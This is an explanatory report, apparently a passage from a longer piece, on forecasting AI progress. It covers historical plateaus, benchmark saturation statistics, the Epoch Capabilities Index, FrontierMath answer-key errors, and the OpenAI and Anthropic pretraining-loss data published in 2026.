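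Changes in method gave better warning than inputs did. Contact precision almost doubled in 2016, two years before the large rise in the main score. Fainter signs appeared earlier. Deep learning was first used in the contest in 2012, according to *Protein tertiary structure modeling driven by deep learning and contact distance prediction* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2019). After that round, Moult and colleagues wrote that new contact methods held "considerable promise" but had "yet to make an impact". Two years later, the overview of the 2014 round credited such methods with "a few spectacular" models. A forecaster who read these reports in 2014 had good grounds to expect improvement, but not a solution by 2020.

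The plateau in speech recognition ended with less warning. The type of network that Seide and colleagues used had already cut errors by 16 percent in earlier work, but only shortly before. Most of the method's ingredients were old, including the combination of neural networks with the standard statistical model of speech. A forecaster in 2005 could have known about that combination but would have had little reason to expect it to succeed.

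Experts were also too cautious once progress had resumed. In 2019 Kryshtafovych and colleagues expected further gains from deep learning, but wrote that the field was "still a long way from the accuracy of X-ray structures". In the next contest, about two thirds of the best models were competitive with experiment. Some experts were also wrong about which methods were needed. CASP's organisers had added a category called refinement in 2008, in which teams improve an existing model, because they believed that only physical simulation could achieve atomic accuracy. AlphaFold2 achieved that accuracy without physical simulation.

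### The stalls that nobody remembers

Speech recognition and protein structure prediction are famous partly because their stalls ended in breakthroughs. A field that stalled in 2002 and never recovered has no such breakthrough to make it well known, and its researchers may have moved on and stopped publishing results. Examples collected from memory will therefore include too many recoveries. Because the two cases in this section were chosen for their endings, they cannot show how often stalls end.

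CASP is a fairer sample than AlphaFold alone, because its organisers set up several categories without knowing which would succeed. By 2020, prediction of single structures and of contacts had both improved rapidly. Prediction of protein complexes had improved only slightly overall since 2018, and methods for estimating a model's accuracy had not improved substantially in several rounds. Refinement had apparently stalled too, with only four methods improving the starting models on average. That stall may be partly an artifact, because teams had begun to build refinement into their original models, which left less to fix. So within one contest, over the same years and with the same growth in data, only some of the stalls ended. The categories are too few and too closely related to give a reliable estimate of how often stalls end.

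The recoveries in speech recognition and protein structure prediction show that a long plateau is not in itself evidence that a technology is near its ceiling. Contact precision, for example, was flat at 20 percent for over a decade and later reached 70 percent. For judging whether a particular plateau will end, cases that did not recover matter just as much. They are harder to find, since NIST stopped testing telephone speech during the years when progress was slowest.

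## Benchmark saturation, where scores flatten because the test runs out

The telephone calls and protein targets in the previous section stayed difficult for twenty years or more, but benchmarks for current AI models often saturate within a year or two of release. The resulting plateau is a measurement artifact, predictable from how the score works.

### Why a percentage score has to flatten

Educational testers have long used a simple formula for the chance that a candidate answers a question correctly:

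P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

Here θ (theta) is the ability of the candidate, who may be a student or an AI model. The difficulty of the question, on the same scale, is b, and a is a slope that sets how sharply the question separates weak candidates from strong ones. A candidate whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. With a = 1 and b = 0, the formula gives:

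| Ability (θ) | Chance of a correct answer | Gain from the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | – |
| 1 | 73.1% | 23.1 points |
| 2 | 88.1% | 15.0 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 7.2 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 2.9 |

Every step in the table is the same increase in ability, but the first adds 23 percentage points to the score and the last adds 3. A model that improved at a steady pace would therefore appear to level off, even though the last step removes about 60 percent of the remaining mistakes.

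Forecasters can undo much of this flattening by converting the score into log odds, ln(P / (1 − P)), which in this formula equals a(θ − b) and so rises linearly with ability. The conversion also matters at the bottom of the scale. Going from 2 to 4 percent adds 0.7 to the log odds, almost as much as going from 10 to 20 percent, while going from 10 to 12 percent adds only 0.2. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) says his early forecasts were too low partly because he failed to appreciate this.

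Converting scores to log odds stops helping near 100 percent. On a test of 100 questions, the one-question difference between 98 and 99 correct answers may be luck, but in log odds it is as large as a rise from 50 to 67 percent.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

The real ceiling of a benchmark is usually below 100 percent because some answers in its answer key are wrong. If a tenth are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 90 percent. A model can score higher only by matching some of the key's wrong answers, so a score above the known ceiling suggests that the model has seen the test.

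These errors can be far more common than the makers of a test expect. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI compiled with expert mathematicians. In October 2025, Epoch AI reported in *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* that 2 percent of the problems had known, uncorrected errors, and it cautiously assumed that the true figure was 10 percent. In a June 2026 revision, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, a total of 42 percent, according to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

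Not every error causes a correct answer to be marked wrong. If all of these had, a model could have scored above 58 percent on the old version only by matching a mistake. By October 2025, models had collectively solved 57 percent of the problems at least once. The two figures may be close by coincidence, but anyone who saw scores level off in the fifties would have struggled to tell whether the limit came from the models or the answer key.

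### Counting the saturated benchmarks

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) examines 60 text-based benchmarks, most of them from the reports that major developers publish with new models. It defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the highest level that seems attainable. If the top models are indistinguishable but score well below that level, it defines the benchmark as stagnant.

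To measure this, they compare the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the gap that chance could produce:

index = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

The two scores are s₁ and s₅, n is the number of questions, and SE is the standard error of the gap. The index is near 1 when the top five models are too close to separate and near 0 when they are clearly apart.

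Suppose a test has 2,500 questions, and the best and fifth-best models score 92 and 90 percent. The square root of 2,500 is 50, so

SE = √[(0.0736 + 0.0900) / 50] = 0.057

R is therefore 0.02 / 0.057 = 0.35, and the index is 0.88. Akhtar and colleagues call anything from 0.7 upwards high saturation.

The textbook version of this formula divides by n rather than its square root, which would cut the standard error to 0.008 and the index to 0.002. By ordinary statistical standards, this test therefore still separates first place from fifth. Akhtar and colleagues used the square root because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the biggest would otherwise hardly ever count as saturated. Switching to n barely changes the ranking of the benchmarks, but only 18 percent of them stay in the same category, out of the study's five.

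The study's best-known result is that 29 of the 60 benchmarks have an index of at least 0.7. That count depends heavily on the choice of formula, so it is safer to rely on the comparisons between kinds of benchmark.

Older benchmarks were more saturated, with 55 percent of those more than five years old having a high index, compared with 43 percent of those less than two years old. This trend is not statistically significant on its own, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors when the researchers analysed all the factors together. The other was size, with larger tests less saturated. Part of the size effect comes from the formula, because a larger test has a smaller standard error, which lowers the index.

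Benchmarks compiled by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age, though the groups differed enough in age to leave some doubt. Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit. Asking for written answers instead of multiple choice did not help either.

### A flat score with room above it

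The index uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so it doesn't measure how much room for improvement is left. If the two models in the example had scored 42 and 40 percent, the index would have been 0.96, higher than it was at 92 and 90, because scores vary more by chance in the middle of the range. Some of the 29 benchmarks may therefore be stagnant rather than saturated. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that stagnation and saturation are often hard to tell apart.

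Stagnant benchmarks are harder for a forecaster to interpret than saturated ones. When scores go flat at 95 percent, the cause is obvious and the remedy is a harder test. When they go flat at 42 percent, the plateau could be a lasting slowdown, a pause or an artifact. The models may lack some ability that only a new method will supply. Akhtar and colleagues point out that such a benchmark can start separating models again after a change like the arrival of reasoning models. Alternatively, the answer key may have so many errors that the real ceiling is 45 percent. Or the test may consist of easy questions and very hard ones, with few in between, so models that have mastered the easy ones could improve for a long time without scoring higher.

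Scores on SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software bugs, flattened partly because of flaws in the test. In *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, Amin (2026) collected scores up to March 2026, when the five best models were within 1.3 points of each other. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the leading models, scored 80.8 percent, almost 20 points below the maximum. Some of those points were probably out of reach for any model, because an OpenAI analysis cited by Akhtar and colleagues found that many of the tasks that models often failed had checks that rejected working solutions.

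SWE-bench could no longer separate the same five models, but they had not become equally capable. Their scores differed by 9.1 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Two easy ways to check any flat score are to look up a second test and to read the questions that every model fails. Both checks work only for a while, because new tests saturate too. By May 2026, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) described GPQA as "clearly saturated".

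### Putting many tests on one scale

A benchmark that lasts two years is too short for a long-run trend, but researchers can join several together if some models have taken more than one of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, do this by applying the testing formula to whole benchmarks:

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which is lower when its questions vary more in difficulty. A computer adjusts all these numbers together to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones.

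Suppose we join two tests that both have a slope of 1, and a model scores 88 percent on the old one and 12 percent on the new one. The model is then 2 units above the old test's difficulty and 2 units below the new test's, so the new test is 4 units harder. If the next model scores 50 percent on the new test, it is 4 units above the old test's difficulty. It would score 98 percent on the old test, only 10 points more than the first model, even though it is 2 units higher on the common scale.

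Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They did not use release dates in the fit, so the steady trend was not built into the method.

Epoch AI maintains a current version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to those two. Each estimate has an uncertainty range. To qualify, a model needs at least four scores between 10 and 90 percent, because scores near 0 or 100 percent carry little information about its capability.

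The slopes explain why the same progress can look different on two tests. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which are equally difficult on this scale but have slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model has to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20 to 80 percent on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. The best models have recently gained 14 points a year. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 percent would take two and a half years on WeirdML and eleven months on ARC-AGI. Someone who followed only ARC-AGI would see a sudden leap and then a plateau, even though the models improved steadily.

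These are some of the estimates for leading models from Epoch AI:

| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 (fixed) |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 (fixed) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 |

The rate of 14 points a year dates from September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models. Models without reasoning training gained only 6 points a year. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, when the index launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of software tasks that a model could complete. The index kept climbing in 2025 and 2026 while one benchmark after another saturated, which is good evidence that their plateaus were artifacts of the tests.

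In the first two rows, the best score hardly moved for almost a year after GPT-4. A shortage of harder questions can't easily explain this, because the calculation now includes much harder tests. But the range for GPT-4 runs from 121 to 130, so the real gain might have been several points.

### What the scale takes for granted

The formula assumes that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 percent. But a multiple-choice test with four options starts at about 25 percent, and a test with a faulty answer key ends below 100. If strong models plateau at that lower maximum, the fit underestimates their capability, so a plateau on one test can show up in the index.

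The choice of curve also determines which steps on the ECI scale count as equal. Another curve might fit the scores about as well and leave the models in nearly the same order, but stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others. So the claim that the ECI is still rising is much safer than the claim that it is rising in a straight line or that its growth rate has doubled (which also depends on break tests). To judge whether a flat benchmark reflects a real plateau, a forecaster mostly needs to know whether the ECI is still rising.

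The index also depends on which tests it includes. Ho and colleagues think their set leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Developers can train models specifically to do well on popular benchmarks, and if they do this more than before, the index will rise faster than the models' usefulness.

Finally, the scale needs tests that the best models still fail. Epoch AI's 90 percent range is about 2 points wide for GPT-5.1, from November 2025, and more than 6 points wide for Claude Fable 5, from June 2026. Some of the widening comes from Fable's distance from the two models whose scores are fixed by definition and so have no uncertainty, but a shortage of hard questions also widens the range. METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks AI can complete, ran into this shortage with Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a range of 5.3 to 66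 hours for that model.

### Whether one number is enough

All of this treats capability as a single quantity, but models clearly have particular strengths. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI in math* gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the highest overall index, 166. Astra scored 170 on mathematics benchmarks alone but 164 on software benchmarks, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) documents that Anthropic's models have been relatively stronger at software for most of their history. The 6-point gap between Astra's mathematics and software scores equals about five months of progress at the recent rate. A gap that size matters a lot when choosing a model, but not much when judging whether progress has stopped.

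*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) applies factor analysis, a method that looks for a few hidden quantities behind many correlated scores, to results collected from a public leaderboard in July 2026. The main analysis covered 96 model configurations, some of them the same model at different settings, that had scores on all twelve chosen benchmarks. Under a standard rule for choosing the number of factors, only one qualified. When Zhu extracted three anyway, the first accounted for 74.5 percent of the benchmarks' shared variation.

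Zhu also predicted each model's score on one benchmark from its scores on the other eleven. For benchmarks of paid professional work, a simple average of the other scores explained 77 percent of the differences between models, and three factors explained 81 percent. The improvement is small but larger than chance would produce. It appeared with linear methods, which worked best, and reversed with decision-tree methods. A single number therefore captures most of the differences between models but probably misses something. Earlier researchers reviewed by Zhu found between one and eight factors, partly because they used different rules for when to stop counting.

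The first factor could be strong partly because models have improved over time. If developers have been improving two unrelated skills, those skills will be correlated in any sample of old and new models. Height and vocabulary are strongly correlated among schoolchildren of different ages because both increase as children grow up, not because one causes the other. Zhu's first factor follows release dates closely. Removing the effect of the date lowered its share from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, but with so few models, the true change could be anything from a small rise to a drop of 33 points.

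A strong common factor does not prove that skills that have risen together will also stall together. An overall index could keep rising because of gains in mathematics after progress in another field has stopped. Someone whose plans depend on one kind of work should follow an index for that work as well as the general one.

### How quickly FrontierMath was used up

A typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. When forecasters made their predictions for 2025, the best score was 2 percent, or 24 percent counting OpenAI's newly announced o3. Their median forecast for the end of that year was 40 percent, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports an actual score of 40.7 percent.

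In August 2025 Todd joined a forecasting panel and predicted that the best score would be 32 percent at the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. Most of the panel expected lower scores. The best score passed his 2026 figure before the end of 2025 and reached 94 percent by September 2026, more than three years ahead of his schedule. He also underestimated progress on a programming test, where he predicted 23 percent for the end of 2026 and models reached 53 percent a year earlier.

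Not all of the rise in FrontierMath scores was a gain in ability, because the answer key was corrected partway through. The best result before the correction was 50 percent, according to the Heidelberg Laureate Forum Foundation's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*. If the old ceiling was as low as 58 percent, that model had already solved 86 percent of what anyone could solve, and the later climb to 94 percent was modest, but if most of the errors were harmless, the climb was very large. A break in a benchmark series that coincides with a new version of the test always raises this doubt, and the only good remedy is to rerun the old models on the new version.

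Scores had little room left to rise in either case. The hardest part of FrontierMath, Tier 4, has 43 problems, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model a score of 98 percent, which amounts to missing one. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, so its own models' results deserve some extra caution. But familiarity with the test cannot explain results on problems nobody had solved, and by Todd's account, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October 2026.

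FrontierMath scores will stay nearly flat from now on, whatever happens to AI's mathematical ability. In September 2026 Epoch AI released a successor, FrontierMath Erdős, in which AI systems have to prove or disprove 68 significant problems that were still open in August, each within a fixed budget. Because there are no known solutions to copy or mark wrongly, the new test avoids several faults of older ones, but the highest achievable score is impossible to know in advance. If scores level off at 40 out of 68, nobody will be able to tell at first whether the other 28 problems need a better model, a bigger budget, or a proof too long for anyone to find.

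## The reported pretraining slowdown of 2023 to 2025 and the 2026 data on it

In November 2024, several news organisations reported that larger AI models were bringing smaller gains than their developers had expected. The evidence was inside the companies, so outsiders argued about the reports for two years with little data. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models back to GPT-3.5, and Anthropic published its own curve twelve days later. Pretraining loss has no limit that models soon reach, so it can still show progress after models reach the top scores on benchmarks.

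### The reports of late 2024

The Information, a technology news site, reported on 9 November 2024 that OpenAI's next large model, then called Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Some OpenAI employees doubted that it was reliably better at programming. Two days later Ilya Sutskever, who had been OpenAI's chief scientist until that May and now ran a rival company, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Bloomberg then reported disappointing results at Google and Anthropic too.

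Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied on social media that "there is no wall". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told an interviewer that scaling would probably continue. Neither published data. The reporters relied largely on unnamed employees, who said results had fallen short of hopes, which can happen even while results are still improving.

Altman and the reporters could both have been right. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model that September, and the model's gains came from reinforcement learning, so AI could keep improving even if pretraining had stalled.

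How long the pretraining stall would last depended on its cause. In December The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had carried out at least two very large training runs for its next model and that each had fallen short. That sounds like an engineering problem, which a company can fix, so the stall might have been temporary. At a conference the same month, Sutskever argued that pretraining in its familiar form would end because computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet to train on. That would suggest a lasting slowdown.

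### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 as evidence

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Andrej Karpathy, one of the company's founders, said it used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. OpenAI reported that it scored 71 percent on the science questions of GPQA, compared with 54 percent for GPT-4o, the company's standard model at the time, and 80 percent for o3-mini, a small reasoning model. On a mathematics competition for schoolchildren, GPT-4.5 scored 37 percent and o3-mini scored 87 percent. OpenAI charged developers 30 times as much for each word they sent to GPT-4.5 as for each word they sent to GPT-4o, and ended developers' access to GPT-4.5 that July.

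The figures support the conclusion that more pretraining still helped, but that reinforcement learning helped more and cost far less. Many observers went further and took them as proof of the slowdown. According to *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, a blog post by Weights & Biases, which sells tools for training models, the team that built GPT-4.5 preferred to judge pretraining by loss rather than benchmarks, and believed that a small improvement in loss could change a model's behaviour a great deal. The team had an obvious interest in that view, and outsiders could not check it because the losses were secret.

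GPT-5 followed in August 2025. After waiting more than two years, people expected a great deal from a model with that name, but it scored only one point higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index than o3, released in April. At the usual rate of 14 points a year, the gain over those four months would have been nearly five points. The disappointment had some basis, although a shortfall of that size is within the index's uncertainty.

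Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, revised his forecasts that month. He had thought it quite possible that larger training runs and much more reinforcement learning would produce a jump in 2025. No jump had come, so he moved his forecast for very advanced AI later, though he thought progress had been somewhat faster than its historical rate. This was a sensible response to the evidence, since he had said in advance what fast progress would look like.

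GPT-5 was poor evidence about large-scale pretraining. According to OpenAI's later figures, the base models of this period were close to GPT-4, so no one could tell from GPT-5's reception what a much better base model would do.

### How to read log-perplexity

A language model reads text in short pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability that it assigned to "chocolate". The tester repeats this for each token in the test text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results:

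L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

N is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. L is the log-perplexity, or pretraining loss. If the next token was "chocolate" and the model gave it a probability of 0.4, the loss on that token would be 0.92. The typical probability that the model gives to the correct token (strictly, the geometric mean) is exp(−L).

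| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Later OpenAI model, unnamed | about 0.76 | 47% |

The losses are from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a summary of OpenAI's announcement. The differences between them look small for such different models, but the lowest achievable loss on any test text is unknown and above zero, because a model can't predict exactly what a programmer will type next when several continuations are equally sensible.

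In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, makes a case for taking loss seriously. He argues that most of modern AI consists of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a huge body of data. A predictor is equivalent to a compressor because a program can store a likely token in fewer bits than an unlikely one. Each token takes an average of 1.43 bits at a loss of 0.99 and 1.10 bits at a loss of 0.76, so the better model would compress the same file to a size 23 percent smaller.

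Pachocki published the figures to support a policy proposal that AI companies agree on common limits, based partly on loss, and cross each one only when they can monitor their models well enough. A steep recent fall in loss makes such limits look more urgent. But publishing the figures gave competitors information about OpenAI's position, and he says the company hesitated for that reason.

### Thirteen models and one break

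OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on a fixed set of text from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, that the loss changed little between GPT-4, in March 2023, and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. It began to improve again with GPT-5.3 and had dropped a long way by GPT-6.2. An unreleased internal model had a lower loss still.

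METR fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out the internal model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) describes the fit, in which the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Getting from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and just under a year at the later rate.

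The factor of seven is a rough estimate. Two lines allow only one break, but the data seem to have three parts: a drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, a long flat stretch, and a steep fall. The first line falls by about 0.07 in total between late 2022 and February 2026. The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was already 0.08, so almost none of that decline comes from the three years that followed. Because the first line's slope is so close to zero, and the factor is calculated by dividing by it, a small change in the slope changes the factor a lot. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR gives a range of about four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted.

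The recent rate of decline in the loss is a little under four times the average for the whole period, which is a steadier basis for comparison. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to November 2026, the loss fell by an average of 0.04 a year, reaching 0.76.

GPT-4.5 does not fit the flat stretch. It had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released fourteen months later, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's reading of the graph. So this expensive model, released in February 2025, was better at prediction than anything else OpenAI sold that year. OpenAI then went back to weaker base models, presumably because they were much cheaper to run, and improved them with reinforcement learning. A graph of its best base model to date would show a step in early 2025 that a graph of its ordinary models lacks, so much of the flat stretch reflects which models OpenAI chose to sell.

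Raschka takes the data as confirmation that pretraining was never plateauing and was just boring compared with reasoning. GPT-4.5 supports his view of what pretraining could do. But the models most of OpenAI's customers were using had nearly constant loss for three years, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that there was no plateau.

### Capability scores during the flat stretch

GPT-4o and o3 show most clearly that capability can rise without a fall in pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that their pretraining losses were roughly the same, but they scored 127 and 149 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. When the index was launched, 5 points corresponded to a doubling in the length of software tasks that a model can complete. If that ratio holds here, the 22-point difference corresponds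 to tasks about 20 times as long.

The index rose from 126 for GPT-4 to 155 for GPT-5.2 Pro over the whole flat stretch, with most of the gain coming late. GPT-4o, released fourteen months after GPT-4, scored only one point higher, so both loss and measured capability were nearly flat at OpenAI over those months. According to Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the index has risen two to three times as fast since reasoning models appeared.

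Loss does not reflect this because testers measure it on the base model, before reinforcement learning begins, and ask for only one token at a time. A reasoning model does well because it can write out pages of working before it answers, and Pachocki accepts that such reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the same point about the company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But large-scale reinforcement learning raised Anthropic's capability scores a great deal and hardly changed its models' losses.

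Anyone can study this trade-off in open-weight models, because their developers publish the weights. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measures the base-model loss of 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. It then fits a linear formula that predicts a model's capability score from that loss and the release date. The formula accounts for 90 percent of the variation in scores.

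In Ivanov's results, two models with equally good base models but release dates a year apart differ by 6.9 points on the index, with a range of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year over the same period, so a company whose loss stayed constant could still expect about half the usual progress. OpenAI did better, averaging more than 10 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 Pro, but that period included the one-time gain from introducing reasoning. Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to the leading closed models, especially if companies stopped improving their base models altogether and had to rely on other methods.

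### The case that OpenAI caught up

The least dramatic explanation of the break is that OpenAI fell behind on pretraining and then caught up. A pseudonymous commenter, gw, argues for this in *gw's Shortform* (2026), mainly from public information. Many people believed that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and Spud dates from about March 2026, close to the break in METR's fit. gw estimates that the next large improvement came five or six months later. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, so OpenAI had time for one or two in that period.

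On this account, OpenAI fixed whatever was wrong, applied two years of ordinary research all at once, and then trained larger models on the computers it had accumulated in the meantime. gw considers this the default explanation, though not a certain one, and criticises METR's report for leaving it out.

A rough calculation shows that a backlog could be large enough to explain the steep fall in loss. Suppose pretraining research normally lowers the loss by r a year, and OpenAI released a two-year backlog over the nine months from February to November 2026, along with nine months of new work. That would be 2.75 years of progress in 0.75 years, or a rate of about 3.7r. To match the observed rate of 0.156 a year, r would have to be 0.042, which is almost exactly the average since GPT-4. Some agreement is expected, because a company that catches up returns to its average. Still, an unusual rate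 of discovery isn't needed to explain the steep fall.

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) provides some evidence that a backlog existed. Patel and Han trained small models on combinations of public model recipes and public collections of training text, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold, or almost doubled each year. Published methods therefore kept improving while OpenAI's loss was flat.

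Their largest experiments, however, used about one two-millionth of the compute that outside estimates give for GPT-4. Some methods work at that scale but fail in large models, and vice versa. They also had to judge the models by easy benchmarks, because loss on a fixed text doesn't compare models fairly when their training text differs.

### Was it AI-assisted research?

Others see the break as a sign that AI has begun to speed up its own development. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks AI labour has already made AI research about twice as fast, without running into a shortage of computing power for experiments. His evidence mostly concerns Anthropic. If the same held at OpenAI, and loss fell in proportion to the speed of research, the doubling would raise the rate of decline from 0.04 to 0.08 a year. That is half the rate needed to fit the data, so AI assistance could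 have contributed but is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Pachocki's expectations also count against this explanation. He thinks a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027, and Lorica adds that he expects AI to contribute to them. He would be unlikely to describe these advances as still to come if they had already caused the fall in 2026.

Sudden accelerations may also come from companies adopting a new training method. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), another pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, looked at the capability scores of OpenAI and Anthropic separately. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024. Anthropic's did not change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. Many people attributed Anthropic's acceleration to AI systems helping with research, though nobody had explained OpenAI's that way, because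 the systems of 2024 were not good enough. To nostalgebraist, both accelerations look like the result of large-scale reinforcement learning, which reached Anthropic a year later than OpenAI.

If that is right, two companies each sped up once, but a forecaster who looked only at the industry's best model would have seen two accelerations and might have expected a third. It also makes a catch-up in OpenAI's pretraining more believable, since companies evidently adopt the same method at different times.

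OpenAI's next few models should help show which explanation is right. Another six months at the recent rate would lower the loss from 0.76 to about 0.68, compared with 0.74 at the long-run average rate. The catch-up account predicts that the decline will soon slow towards the long-run rate as the backlog runs out, whereas research that keeps getting faster should keep the loss falling quickly. Continued growth in the size of training runs could also keep it falling quickly for a while, so a continued fast decline would be weaker evidence than a slowdown.

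### Could the shape be an artifact?

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about trends in AI, raised the concern that the shape of OpenAI's graph might come from the measurement. OpenAI admits that the test set is small. Small samples are noisy, but much of the noise cancels here because the test uses the same text for every model. Unusually hard passages would be hard for all 13 models, which would shift the whole curve without changing its shape. A small sample is very unlikely to produce three flat years and then several improvements in a row by chance.

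The text is all code from one company, and this narrowness is more worrying than the small sample size. Ivanov reports Ord's objection that developers have increasingly emphasized programming, so recent models may predict code much better without predicting everything else much better. Ivanov tested this on open-weight models, using nine collections of text newer than anything the models had trained on. Losses on code, web pages and miscellaneous text were strongly correlated, and his main result did not depend on which he used. That answers much of the objection but not all of it, because the correlations were weaker for single collections, and OpenAI's test is a single collection.

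A change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, could also distort the graph. OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. Loss is an average per token. If the new tokenizer split the same code into 5 percent fewer tokens, each token would carry more information, and a model with a loss of 0.91 under the old tokenizer would have a loss of 0.96 under the new one. The graph would then not show a real improvement of 0.05 between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

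An error of that kind would happen only once, when OpenAI switched tokenizers. It could not keep the curve flat from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, and it could cause the 2026 drop only if OpenAI changed tokenizers again. Any distortion is therefore most likely in the first part of the flat stretch. The capability index was also nearly flat then, so the error is unlikely to be hiding a large gain.

### Anthropic's curve and METR's explanation

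Anthropic's losses, which Kaplan published on 4 December 2026, are the best outside check because they come from different models and a different text. Techkoll reports that, in METR's assessment, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. The change may be less clear partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was relatively flat. The two series use different data, so we can't use them to tell which company had the better base model at a given date.

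The comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic weakens both extreme readings. OpenAI's small test set would not explain why Anthropic shows a milder acceleration too. If pretraining had reached a general limit in 2023, Anthropic's loss should also have been flat. The catch-up account fits best, perhaps combined with some speed-up common to both companies, because it predicts a sharper break at OpenAI, which had stalled.

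Capability scores did not rise faster after the sudden fall in loss, which is puzzling because loss is supposed to track something like intelligence. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 11 points from GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 to GPT-6 Astra, which led with 166 points in September 2026. That is between 14 and 15 points a year, the same rate as before the fall in loss. METR also finds no break at that time in its own capability index.

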